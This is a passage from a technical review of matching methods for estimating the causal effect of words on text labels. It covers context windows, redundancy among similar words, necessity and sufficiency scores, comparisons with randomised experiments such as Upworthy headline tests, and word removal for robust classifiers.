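Cutting the context short preserves overlap but can leave out whatever determined the label, as it probably did in the "refreshing" pair. In the invented sentence "a free book so I read it on holiday and found it boring", Wang and Culotta's window reduces the context of "free" to "a … book so I read it". This leaves out "boring", which comes eleven words after "free". The best match might be "a short book so I read it twice", from a positive review. The pair would then count as evidence that "free" makes a sentence negative, although "boring" was responsible.

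If complaints beyond the window are equally common after "free" and after its substitutes, such errors cancel over many pairs and only add noise. If the rates differ, the errors cause bias. For example, people might try free books they would never have bought, so that 60 percent of the sentences with "free" end in a complaint, compared with 40 percent of their matches. If the label is negative exactly when the sentence ends in a complaint, "free" will seem to lower the share of positive labels by 20 percentage points. In general, the bias is the difference in the hidden feature's frequency multiplied by the feature's effect on the label.

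This bias persists even when the contexts within the window are identical, so more data would not reduce it and measuring match similarity would not reveal it.

Widening the window to the whole sentence would include "boring", but few collections contain a close match for a whole sentence. A compromise is to match closely on the nearby words and roughly on the rest, for instance by requiring a sentiment classifier to give both sentences similar scores once the tested words are removed. This uses Gui and Veitch's idea of keeping what predicts the label, but the matches would also reflect any spurious correlations that the sentiment classifier has learned.

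### Which matches look right to people?

Unlike most data, matched texts can be read, so anyone can judge whether a pair is a fair comparison. Roberts and colleagues designed their method with this in mind. It matches documents on their topics and on a propensity score, which measures how strongly the remaining word choices predict treatment. In their study of Chinese social media, the treatment was having a post censored. Matching on propensity scores alone might pair a post about protests with one about pornography, and matching on topics alone might pair a post about a political march with one about a holiday parade. Analysts who read the pairs can see whether the representation misses such a distinction, or whether the limit on distance is too loose.

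Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, turned such reading into an experiment. They combined 26 representations of text with five distance measures and used each of the 130 combinations to match Fox News articles with CNN articles. Thirteen combinations produced no pairs. They then had online participants rate 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated articles) to 10 (articles about exactly the same event). About nine people rated each pair. The table shows three of the combinations.

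| Method | Pairs found | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts weighted towards rarer words, cosine distance | 582 | 7.06 |
| 30 topics and a treatment score, each sorted into 3 bins | 50 | 5.69 |
| 10 topics and a treatment score, each sorted into 2 bins | 1,605 | 1.41 |

The methods that use topics and a treatment score, which resemble the method of Roberts and colleagues, produced either many poor pairs or a few better ones. Word counts with cosine distance did well on both the number and the quality of pairs. Their lead over embeddings is less certain, since the best method based on word counts scored 7.16 and the best based on embeddings scored 6.37, with standard errors of at least 0.4. The embeddings came from Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word the same numbers in every context, so we can infer little from the experiment about BERT or its successors.

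The rating task also favoured word counts, because they preserve the names and flight numbers that identify a news event. In reviews, "gripping from start to finish" and "tedious from start to finish" could describe the same film and still be a bad match. Raters would instead have to judge whether the two contexts, with the tested words hidden, express the same opinion. Mozer and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the evaluation in their own field. People need not read every pair, since a model trained on the 505 rated pairs predicted the ratings of 472 new ones with a correlation of 0.94.

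### Checks on an estimate

The simplest check is to recompute a word's effect with different minimums for match similarity, like the one Shan and colleagues set. If the effect shrinks as the minimum rises, distant matches were probably producing it. But raising the minimum also changes which sentences remain. If they are all stock phrases such as "it's … to see a movie that", the effect may have changed because the word works differently in those phrases. No minimum cosine similarity is safe for every dataset, so an analyst should read matched pairs at several levels before choosing one.

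The number of usable matches shows how much evidence is left, but the count should account for how often each matched sentence is reused. Suppose 24 sentences contain a word, but only six different sentences serve as their matches, four times each. The matched side of the comparison is then about as noisy as an average of six labels, not 24. In general, if sentence j serves as a match K_j times, the effective number of matches is (Σ K_j)² / Σ K_j².

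Comparing the full sentences containing a word with their full matches can show that the matching window is too narrow. Roberts and colleagues check whether words that predict treatment are equally common in both groups after matching. For a word test, checking words that predict the label, including those outside the window, is just as important. If "boring" appears in 12 percent of the sentences with "free" and 4 percent of their matches, the estimated effect of "free" isn't trustworthy. This check can miss complaints in unusual wording, so it helps to read some pairs as well.

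Neutral words such as "film" and "movie" can also show how much error remains in the estimates, because their true effects should be close to zero. If twenty neutral words have estimated effects between −0.3 and 0.4, an estimate of 0.4 for "Spielberg" could be due to error alone. If their estimates tend to have the same sign as their raw correlations with the label, matching has not removed all the confounding. The neutral words should be about as common as the tested word and about as strongly correlated with the label, since words with no raw correlation could get estimates near zero even if matching failed. Even then, a tested word may have confounders that the neutral words lack.

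Changing the embedding or the window width shows whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice. The choice can matter a lot. Mozer and colleagues' methods found 30,647 different pairs, 77 percent of which came from only one method. Keith and colleagues recommend reporting how estimates vary with such decisions. If a word's effect changes sign between two reasonable embeddings, the data don't support a conclusion about that word. Agreement between embeddings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every embedding of a five-word window omits the words outside it.

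None of these checks can rule out a confounder that the text doesn't record, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends a tutorial by Rosenbaum on his software for doing this with matched data. His approach uses a number Γ, the most by which a hidden factor could multiply a text's odds of containing the word. In pairs where one text is positive and the other negative, the probability that the positive text is the one with the word is 1/2 if there is no hidden factor and no effect. With a hidden factor of strength Γ and still no effect, that probability can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ).

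In the earlier example of McNemar's test, the positive text was the one with the word in 40 of the 50 pairs with different labels. If Γ is 2, the probability of this in any one pair is at most two thirds, and 40 or more such pairs would occur by chance only 3 percent of the time. If Γ is 2.5, they would occur 12 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so no sentence should serve as a match twice. It also assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor predicts the label almost perfectly, as the complaints after "free" do. Those complaints, at 60 percent against 40, correspond to a Γ of 2.25, which gives a probability of 6 percent. A hidden factor of that strength could therefore explain the result, even though its probability under McNemar's test is about two in 100,000.

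## Why does a genuine word's effect shrink beside similar words?

Even a perfect match can make a genuine word look spurious. Cheng and colleagues give the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". To test "excellent", matching looks for the same sentence with another word in its place, such as "This movie is long and marvelous". That sentence is still positive because of "marvelous", so the pair adds nothing to the estimated effect of "excellent". Testing "marvelous" also gives zero because "excellent" remains, even though either word alone would be enough to make the sentence positive.

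This is redundant evidence, meaning that several words each support the same label and removing any one of them doesn't change it. The estimate of zero is correct, because removing "excellent" leaves the label unchanged. But the effect of "Spielberg" is also zero, so the effect alone can't tell the two words apart, even with more data and closer matches.

### How far the effect falls

Cheng and colleagues measured this shrinkage in the Kindle book reviews. For each sentence, they counted the positive words other than the tested word and subtracted the number of negative words. They then averaged the effects of positive words at each value of this difference. For negative words, they did the same with the subtraction reversed.

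| Surplus of other words with the same sentiment | Mean effect of positive words | Mean effect of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

With labels coded as 1 and 0, a positive word raised the share of positive labels by about 55 percentage points in sentences whose other words were balanced between positive and negative, but by only 24 points when the other words included three more positive words than negative ones. The effect of a negative word shrank similarly beside other negative words, except that a surplus of one made no difference.

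A genuine word's effect shrinks beside similar words because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose each positive word adds 2 to the log odds of a positive label, starting from even odds. The first word raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, the second to 98 percent and the third to 99.8 percent. All three words have the same coefficient, but their effects are 38, 10 and less than 2 percentage points.

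The measured effect declines less than this, possibly because the comparisons were imperfect. An effect of 0.239 means the estimated share of positive labels without the tested word was at most 76 percent, which is low for sentences with three surplus positive words. Some of the comparison sentences probably lacked those other words. If so, closer matching would make the effect shrink further. The mix of tested words may also differ between rows, since milder words might be more common in sentences full of praise. The paper gives neither the number of sentences in each row nor a margin of error.

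A word's average effect therefore depends on the other words in its sentences. Two positive words can both have the effects in the table and still have different averages. If 80 percent of the first word's sentences have no surplus and 20 percent have a surplus of three, its average effect is 0.49. If the proportions are reversed for the second word, its average is 0.30. The spurious word in the earlier example, with 20 positive sentences, three negative ones and useless matches, would score 0.37 on this scale, so it would rank above the second word.

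Wang and Culotta's narrow window can hide this shrinkage by inflating the word's estimated effect. If "marvelous" is more than five words away from "excellent", the matched sentence need not contain any similar word. It may well be negative, and the estimated effect of "excellent" then includes the effect of "marvelous".

### Tests that remove one piece at a time

Redundancy affects any test that removes one piece of evidence and leaves the rest. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when testing language models trained to choose between fixed answers. They deleted each passage of a document in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. On 3,279 questions, the passage whose deletion caused the largest fall was one that people had marked as evidence in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on which of eight models was tested.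 They then trained a simple model to predict those same falls from the language model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the text. The simple model's top choice was marked as evidence in 74 to 90 percent of cases. The two methods did about equally well on questions where one passage alone could change the prediction, but the simple model did better on the others, which included questions with duplicate evidence.

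One remedy is to remove words in pairs. Write f(A, B) for the probability of a positive label with both words present, f(A) and f(B) for the probability with only one, and f(∅) for the probability with neither. The interaction between the words is

f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

If either word alone is enough for a positive label and the sentence is negative without them, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the label is positive only when both words are present, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative value therefore suggests that the words are redundant.

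*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested measures of word interaction by planting invented words in Portuguese training data. One word was meant to decide a label alone, two to be interchangeable, and two to work only together. Measures that average the interaction over many combinations of the other words detected the redundancy between the interchangeable words, but a Bayesian method did not. The planted pattern didn't hold for the other two types, so the experiment supports using the averaging measures only for redundant words.

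These tests examine a model, which will score any altered text, whereas a researcher using matching has to find the altered text in the data. To test "excellent" and "marvelous" together, the researcher needs enough sentences that contain both and similar sentences that contain neither, and has to know in advance which words are interchangeable.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues propose to keep testing one word at a time but to ask two different questions about it. The probability of necessity concerns positive sentences that contain the word, and is the chance that they would have been negative without it:

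PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | T = 1, Y = 1)

The probability of sufficiency concerns negative sentences that lack the word, and is the chance that adding it would have made them positive:

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 0, Y = 0)

Each question concerns two versions of the same sentence, and the data never contain both. To answer these questions, Cheng and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that a word may affect different sentences by different amounts but never in opposite directions. Under this assumption, "excellent" can turn some negative sentences positive and leave others unchanged, but it cannot turn a positive sentence negative.

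For a positive word, this leaves three types of sentence. In comparable contexts, a sentence has a chance p₁ of a positive label with the word and p₀ without it. The table shows how 100 sentences divide among the three types in two invented cases, one with little redundancy and one with a lot.

| Type of sentence | Share | p₁ = 0.90, p₀ = 0.40 | p₁ = 0.98, p₀ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive with or without the word | p₀ | 40 | 85 |
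| Positive only with the word | p₁ − p₀ | 50 | 13 |
| Negative with or without the word | 1 − p₁ | 10 | 2 |

With the word present, the first two types are positive, and only the second depends on the word. Without the word, the last two types are negative, and again only the second would change. Therefore

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In the first case, necessity is 50/90, or 0.56, and sufficiency is 50/60, or 0.83. In the second, necessity is 13/98, or 0.13, and sufficiency is 13/15, or 0.87. The ordinary effect, p₁ − p₀, falls from 0.50 to 0.13. Necessity also falls sharply, because the other words already make a positive label likely, but sufficiency hardly changes. For a negative word, the same formulas use the chances of a negative label.

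Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these formulas for causes and effects in general. They note that the formula for sufficiency matches what psychologists call causal power, the effect a cause would have if all other causes were suppressed. For "excellent", that means its effect when "marvelous" is absent. They also show that under monotonicity the ordinary effect is the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, so it is small whenever a word is unnecessary.

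### Why not use sufficiency alone?

Joshi and colleagues come close to doing so, since they define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. But some words that affect the label are necessary without being sufficient, as "not" can be. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from hate speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" is necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

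Balkır and colleagues estimate both scores for a classifier's predictions by changing several words at once. For necessity, they replace the tested word, sometimes along with others, and check whether the prediction changes. For sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others and check whether the prediction stays the same. They found that the two scores for identity terms correspond to different kinds of false alarm. For example, if the word "women" is enough to make a classifier predict hate speech, the classifier would probably flag harmless sentences about women.

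Using both scores brings back part of the redundancy problem. As written, Cheng and colleagues' algorithm removes the words with the lowest necessity as well as those with the lowest sufficiency, so it can remove a genuine word merely because that word tends to appear beside similar ones. A later paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), ranks words by a weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights, the sum falls 28 percent, from 1.39 in the first invented case to 1.00 in the second, while the ordinary effect falls 74 percent.

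Sufficiency is also hard to estimate where redundancy is greatest, because the formula divides by 1 − p₀. Suppose the word appears in 24 sentences, the average in the IMDB data. If one more of them were labeled negative, p₁ would fall by 0.04. That would lower sufficiency by 0.07 if p₀ is 0.40, but by 0.28 if p₀ is 0.85. If every sentence is positive without the word, the formula becomes 0/0. The data contain no negative sentences that the word could have changed, so they can't show whether it would have been sufficient.

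The division also magnifies leftover confounding. If "Spielberg" appears in glowing reviews, p₀ might be 0.95. Suppose imperfect matching puts p₁ at 0.97, although the name makes no difference. The ordinary effect is only 0.02, but the estimated sufficiency is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40. The measure can therefore raise the scores of spurious words in enthusiastic sentences as well as those of genuine ones.

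Cheng and colleagues estimated p₁ and p₀ with two logistic regressions, one fitted to the sentences with the word and one to those without. They used BERT embeddings, compressed to between 3 and 50 numbers, as covariates. They tested words that appeared in more than ten sentences, so for the rarest words the first regression may have had more covariates than examples. They argue that the method doesn't need accurate values, only the right order of words and the right sign for each effect. But errors that are much larger for some words than for others will still change the order.

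### What negation does to the formulas

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity fails when a sentence contains a word like "not", "never" or "hardly". There is then a fourth type of sentence, which is positive only without the word being studied. The difference p₁ − p₀ becomes the number of sentences that word makes positive minus the number it makes negative, instead of the number of sentences of a single type.

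Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl can give only a range for each probability, even if there is no confounding. For a word with p₁ at least as large as p₀, the ranges are

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The earlier formulas give the lower ends of these ranges. In the case with heavy redundancy, necessity lies between 0.13 and 0.15 and sufficiency between 0.87 and 1, so the conclusion still holds. It fails in Eisenstein's balanced language, where half of all sentences are negated. "Delicious" has p₁ = p₀ = 0.5 there, so both formulas give 0, and both ranges run from 0 to 1. If we compare "delicious" with "disappointing", necessity and sufficiency are both actually 1, because the swap reverses every sentence. Eisenstein also notes that the frequency of negation may vary between datasets, so the size of the error may vary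 too.

The way Cheng and colleagues average over sentences could shrink a genuine word's effect further. Their algorithm computes 1 − p₀/p₁ for each context and then takes the mean. In a plain context with p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, the result is 0.89. In a negated context the two probabilities swap, and the result is 1 − 0.9/0.1, or −8, which can't be a probability. One such context would cancel nine plain ones. This happens only if the regressions capture the reversal, so a model that handles negation better would give a worse average. Choosing the positive or negative version of the formula for each context, instead of once for each word, would avoid the problem.

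### How well did the new measures sort words?

Cheng and colleagues tested their measures on Wang and Culotta's four datasets and hand-labelled words. For each dataset, they listed the words that looked most spurious, taking as many words as people had labelled spurious, and reported the share of the list that had that label. In one version, they ranked words directly by the effect or by necessity and sufficiency. In the other, they trained a word classifier with additional features, as Wang and Culotta had done. The last row of the table gives the share of spurious words among all the labelled ones, which is the average score for picking from those words at random.

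| Share of listed words that were spurious | IMDB | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, ranked directly | 0.348 | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.625 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, ranked directly | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.289 | 0.611 |
| Effect, with word classifier | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.736 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, with word classifier | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
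| Random picks from the labelled words | 0.341 | 0.543 | 0.354 | 0.615 |

The new measures did better in six of the eight comparisons and worse in two, both of them direct rankings on toxicity data. Many of the differences amount to only a few words. The reported decimals are consistent with lists of 89, 119, 38 and 72 words. If those are the sizes, the gain from direct ranking would be one word on Kindle, and the loss on toxic comments would be five. The largest gain, on IMDB with the word classifier, would be 13 words out of 89, or about two standard errors if we treat the two lists as independent.

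The comparison with random picks is less flattering. On IMDB, 90 of the 264 labelled words were spurious, so ranking by effect did about as well as chance, and only necessity and sufficiency with the word classifier did clearly better. On Kindle, where 119 of 219 were spurious, all four methods did worse than chance. Direct ranking was close to chance on tweets, and on toxic comments the new measures fell below it. Only the word classifiers did well on toxicity. (For toxic comments, the table uses Wang and Culotta's count of 73 genuine words. Cheng and colleagues print 63, which would raise the chance level to 0.388.)

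These comparisons assume that Cheng and colleagues ranked only labelled words, which the paper leaves unclear. If they ranked every candidate word and counted unlabelled ones as errors, chance would be 90/366 (0.246) on IMDB, and all four methods would beat it. On Kindle, chance would be 119/270 (0.441), so the two direct rankings would do about as well as chance and the two word classifiers would do worse. The paper's description of the word classifier adds to the doubt, because it says the method selects words whose probability of being spurious is below a threshold, which would be the most genuine words. This is probably a writing error, since the classifiers did well on toxicity.

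These figures also cannot be compared with the AUCs that Wang and Culotta reported. The share of a list that is spurious depends on a single cut-off, and the share expected by chance rises with the overall proportion of spurious words, whereas random guessing always gives an AUC of 0.5. Wang and Culotta's AUC was higher for toxic comments than for tweets, but in Cheng and colleagues' table every method scores higher on tweets, where spurious words are much more common.

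The later paper by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues does report AUC, but for different data: food reviews, a larger collection of IMDB reviews and another set of film-review sentences. A language model from OpenAI labelled the words, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. Necessity and sufficiency gave the highest AUC on all three datasets, exceeding 0.8 in one setting. These results are better evidence that the measures can tell spurious words from genuine ones, although the later study also changed how it selected candidate words and represented sentences.

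Neither paper reports whether the improvement came from words affected by redundancy. A researcher could check by recording how often each genuine word appears beside similar words. If sufficiency corrects the problem, it should mainly improve results for words that usually appear beside similar ones and make little difference for the others.

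## Do the estimates agree with randomised experiments?

Most of the evidence that matching can separate spurious from genuine word correlations comes from simulated data and from people's opinions about words. A randomised experiment, in which some readers see a text with the word and others see it without, is a more direct test, but few studies of text include one. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024), for example, evaluates its method only on three partly artificial datasets built with language-model simulations. Three studies have used the reactions of real readers.

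### Swapping one word in one sentence

Wang and Culotta (2019), in *When do Words Matter?*, estimated the effect of replacing one word with another in a single sentence. In their example of an Airbnb listing, "There are plenty of boutiques nearby" may make the flat sound more desirable than "There are plenty of shops nearby". The same swap should matter less in a sentence about shops ten minutes' ride away.

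Their matching estimator takes the sentence without the word "shops" and finds the 30 most similar sentences that contain "boutiques" and the 30 most similar that contain "shops". Similarity is the cosine between word counts, with more weight on rarer words. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average labels:

τ̂ = (1/30) Σ Y ("boutiques" neighbours) − (1/30) Σ Y ("shops" neighbours)

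For Airbnb, the label Y was 1 if the neighbourhood had less crime than its city as a whole. For tweets and Yelp reviews, it was the author's gender, inferred from the first name. None of these labels came from readers. In the Airbnb data, if 27 of the 30 "boutiques" neighbours and 24 of the 30 "shops" neighbours had Y = 1, the estimate would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Its standard error would be about 0.09, so an estimate for one sentence is very noisy.

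Three alternatives used forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The first trained a single forest on all sentences containing either word and predicted the label with each word in turn. The second trained a separate forest for each word. The third, a causal forest, grouped the sentences so that the estimated effect of the swap differed as much as possible between groups.

A fifth method was a logistic regression with three features: how strongly the rest of the sentence predicted the label, and the coefficients of the old and new words in an ordinary classifier. Wang and Culotta trained it on experimental results from two websites and tested it on the third.

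### The Mechanical Turk trials

For the experiments, Wang and Culotta considered only word pairs that were paraphrases, shared a part of speech and included at least one word that correlated with the label. For each of the four methods (matching and the three forests), they took the ten pairs with the largest estimated effects on each website. For each pair, they chose the sentences with the largest, median and smallest estimated effects. This gave 120 sentences per website, each in two versions.

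Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each version of a sentence from 1 to 5 for how desirable the flat seemed or how likely the author was to be male. No worker saw both versions. The measured effect of a swap was the difference between the two median ratings.

| Correlation with the measured effects | Yelp | Twitter | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.474 | 0.291 | 0.076 |
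| Single forest | 0.747 | 0.333 | 0.049 |
| Separate forests | 0.680 | 0.279 | 0.109 |
| Causal forest | 0.645 | 0.338 | 0.096 |
| Classifier trained on other trials | 0.783 | 0.210 | 0.139 |

Matching came last of the five methods on Yelp, third on Twitter and fourth on Airbnb. Only the Yelp result clearly separates it from the others. With 120 pairs of sentences, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.09, so the order on Twitter could be due to chance and no method did detectably better than guessing on Airbnb. (The paper gives the number of cases as 687, but that is the number of workers whose answers it kept. The design yields 360 pairs.)

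On Yelp, matching was also poor at predicting whether an effect was positive or negative. Its AUC was 0.571, compared with 0.607 to 0.707 for the forests and 0.803 for the trained classifier.

Wang and Culotta conclude that the estimates align well with the experiments, which is fair for Yelp but not for Airbnb. They suggest that agreement is worse on Airbnb because desirability is more subjective than gender. But two workers' ratings correlated almost as well on Airbnb (0.51) as on Yelp (0.56). The Airbnb labels, which all five methods shared, are a more likely cause. They are based on the local crime rate, which someone reading about boutiques doesn't know, and which Wang and Culotta acknowledge may be a poor proxy for desirability.

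Matching did better when the researchers read each method's 20 top-ranked swaps for each website. They judged 92 percent of matching's swaps acceptable, compared with 67 percent of the causal forest's.

Results from the trained classifier also give some experimental support to the finding that a word has less effect alongside similar words. On all three websites, a swap was less likely to raise the rating by more than half a point when the rest of the sentence already suggested a higher rating.

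### News headlines

Companies run much larger experiments, called A/B tests, by showing visitors different versions of a page at random. The news site Upworthy tested its headlines this way between 2013 and 2015 and counted the clicks. In *Words That Matter*, Lemaire, Yin and Netzer (2025) used 1,558 of these tests in which only the headline varied, covering 7,498 headlines. They estimated the effects of 43 word lists rather than single words. The lists included words for anger, visual language and second-person pronouns such as "you".

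They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks at once: predicting the click rate, predicting whether the headline contained a word from the list, and guessing hidden words. The first two tasks encourage the embedding, λ, to keep whatever is related to both the listed words and the clicks. The method then combines a predicted click rate, Q, with a propensity score, e:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [Q(1, λ) − Q(0, λ) + T(Y − Q(1, λ))/e(λ) − (1 − T)(Y − Q(0, λ))/(1 − e(λ))]

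The difference between the two Q terms is the predicted effect. The remaining terms correct this prediction using its errors on real headlines. An error counts more if the headline has a listed word but was unlikely to, or lacks one but was likely to have one. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensity scores are right. With simulated clicks and a true effect of 1, the method's estimates stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, while the simple difference in means rose above 2 as confounding grew.

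Real clicks provide a weaker check, because an A/B test randomises the whole headline. For this reason, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which compares headlines with and without a question in 417 Upworthy tests, interprets the result as the effect of the whole headline. A test isolates the effect of a word only if nothing else changes, but the pairs of headlines that Lemaire and colleagues compared differed by almost 18 words on average.

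Lemaire and colleagues show one pair of headlines that differ only in the word "watch". The headline with the word had a click rate 0.033 percentage points lower, and their model estimated a drop of 0.043 points. In a pair with four changed words, the observed drop was 0.515 points and the estimate was 0.094. Across 128,390 pairs, the gap between the observed difference and the estimate tended to widen as more words changed, while the model's estimates stayed stable. They take this as evidence that the model removes confounding.

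A model that always predicted almost no effect would produce much the same pattern, since small edits rarely change click rates much and large ones sometimes do. The close agreement on "watch" is also mostly luck. The average headline had 3,577 views and a click rate of about 1.1 percent, so the difference between two such headlines has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, which is larger than the largest effect the model estimated for any word list (0.15 points).

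Lemaire and colleagues also compared their estimates with earlier studies of the same kinds of words, many of them laboratory experiments. They scored each list as the number of studies that found a positive effect minus the number that found a negative one, divided by the total number of studies.

| Method | Correlation with earlier studies | Correlation with simple difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.33 | 0.11 |
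| Lasso regression on all the word lists | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Embedding without fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Simple difference in click rates | 0.08 | 1 |
| Propensity weighting on word counts | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary regression on all the word lists | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned model agreed best with the earlier studies. Its lead over the lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, could easily be due to chance, because a correlation across 43 lists has a standard error of about 0.15. The fine-tuned model also estimated that "you" words reduce clicks on Upworthy, although the experiments that Lemaire and colleagues cite found that such words help.

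The second column uses the simple difference, which pools all the tests. This compares headlines about different stories and loses the benefit of randomisation, so the column is not a comparison with the experiments, even though the data come from them. For words about men, the simple difference is +0.15 points, while an ordinary regression that compares headlines within the same test and adjusts for the other word lists gives −0.02. The low correlation of 0.11 is therefore not evidence for or against the fine-tuned model.

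Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that 22 percent of the tests may not have been properly randomised. The likely cause is a web cache that showed every visitor the same version for a while before switching to another. Lemaire and colleagues don't mention excluding these tests, but the effect on their results is probably small, since teams that repeated earlier analyses without the suspect tests found nearly identical results.

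### Humility in political arguments

Tierney and colleagues avoided the problem of headlines that differ in many ways by having people write and edit texts for the experiment. They studied how expressing humility changes readers' views of a political argument. Writers produced 176 humble and 167 non-humble arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration. Other participants then edited each argument to reverse its humility, trying to leave everything else unchanged. For example, "Gun control needs to be passed immediately" became "I think that gun control should be passed soon".

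A third group rated the arguments on five-point scales. After the researchers removed edits that had changed humility in the wrong direction, 1,682 texts and 6,195 evaluations remained. They estimated the effect of humility by matching the humble and non-humble versions of each argument and averaging the differences in ratings. Humility lowered perceived aggression by 0.57 points, informativeness by 0.17 and persuasiveness to the reader by 0.16.

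Because the true effects were known, the researchers could test methods that adjust for text. They created 100 datasets by selecting texts according to how respectful they were, which made respect a confounder. In the harder version, they also altered the ratings to make respect matter more. The methods had to remove this confounding without information about which texts were edits of which others.

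In the harder version, propensity weighting based on word counts almost always recovered the true effect. Regression on the same word counts did not, so a simple representation wasn't enough by itself. Both methods based on language models failed. TextCause consistently found no effect, and Gui and Veitch's method gave roughly the same estimates as making no adjustment.

Tierney and colleagues blame the way these models learn. Humility is part of the text, so a model trained on the full text can learn to recognise it. The model then places humble and non-humble arguments in separate regions of the embedding, and overlap fails even though comparable texts exist. In one dataset, with aggression as the outcome, Gui and Veitch's method gave 33 percent of texts a propensity score outside 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 17 percent for word counts.

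This can't be the whole explanation, because Gui and Veitch's method failed even for the two ratings of persuasiveness, where its figures were 15 and 17 percent, no worse than those for word counts. Tierney and colleagues suggest that the model may also have failed to capture respect, learning other features that predicted the ratings but not humility. Fewer than 1,700 texts may also be too few to fine-tune a language model well.

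### Hiding the treatment from the model

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) gives the same warning about embeddings and proposes removing information about the treatment from them. But confounders also predict the treatment, so removing everything that predicts it would remove them too. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) instead hid only the words that define the treatment while training the model. They tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the treatment was using positive rather than negative sentiment words. In one setting, their method gave 96 percent of reviews propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2 percent for Gui and Veitch's method. Its bias was 0.03, compared with 0.15 without any adjustment.

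Matching on sentence context already takes this precaution by deleting the tested word before computing the embedding. Lemaire and colleagues deleted the listed words for their simpler embedding method but don't mention doing so for their fine-tuned model. They also don't report that model's propensity scores, so it may have the fault that Tierney and colleagues found.

Compressing the embedding may also help, as it did in Shan and colleagues' simulations. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the results against a clinical trial. Reducing two language-model embeddings to 200 dimensions moved the estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. The evidence is weak because all the estimates were so imprecise that their confidence intervals included both the trial's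 result and zero.

### Which labelled datasets resemble the experiments?

All three studies of wording measured readers' reactions, which a word can cause, so their results apply most directly to datasets labelled by readers. They apply less directly to star ratings, which reviewers chose for their own reviews. Lin and colleagues argue that when annotators receive texts at random, the dataset is in effect a randomised experiment, with no confounding from outside the text. Their examples include the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains film-review sentences labelled by annotators, and MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. MNLI fits their argument less well because workers wrote many of its sentences to suit a label they had been given.

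The toxic comments and tweets used to test matching on sentence context also resemble the experiments, but the raters judged whole comments rather than single sentences.

Even the best of these datasets randomise only who reads a text, not its wording. An author who wrote "Spielberg" also chose the rest of the sentence. The datasets are therefore more like the Upworthy tests, which varied whole headlines, than the Mechanical Turk trials, which varied a single word. Matching still has to separate the word's effect from that of its context.

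The Yelp trials are somewhat encouraging for star ratings, because the labels there were also facts about the author and estimates based on them still predicted readers' reactions fairly well. The Airbnb trials show that such estimates can fail when readers can't infer the label from the text. Star ratings are probably closer to the Yelp case, since a reader can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a book.

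None of these experiments tested whether matching estimates an effect near zero for a spurious word. The Mechanical Turk trials included only pairs of words with large estimated effects, so they provide little evidence about effects that matching missed. A high correlation also wouldn't rule out a constant error. If matching added 0.3 to every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but "Spielberg" would appear to affect the label. Averaging over many sentences should make the estimate for a word less noisy than the single-sentence estimates in the trials, but it wouldn't remove a constant error.

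## Does acting on the estimates make a classifier more robust?

The estimates can be useful without being exact, because a developer mainly needs to know which words a classifier should ignore, or roughly how much influence each should have. Researchers have used this information to delete words, to create new training texts, and to penalise models that give a word the wrong amount of influence. All of these methods can improve accuracy on texts where a spurious correlation misleads the classifier, but they often reduce it on texts where the correlation helps.

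### Removing words

Wang and Culotta used their word classifier to estimate how likely each candidate word was to be spurious. They then removed words from the text classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. AUC on the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 points for Kindle reviews, but AUC on the majority group fell by about 20 points in both datasets. For toxic comments and tweets, they measured accuracy, which rose on the minority group by up to 20 points for comments and 30 points for tweets.

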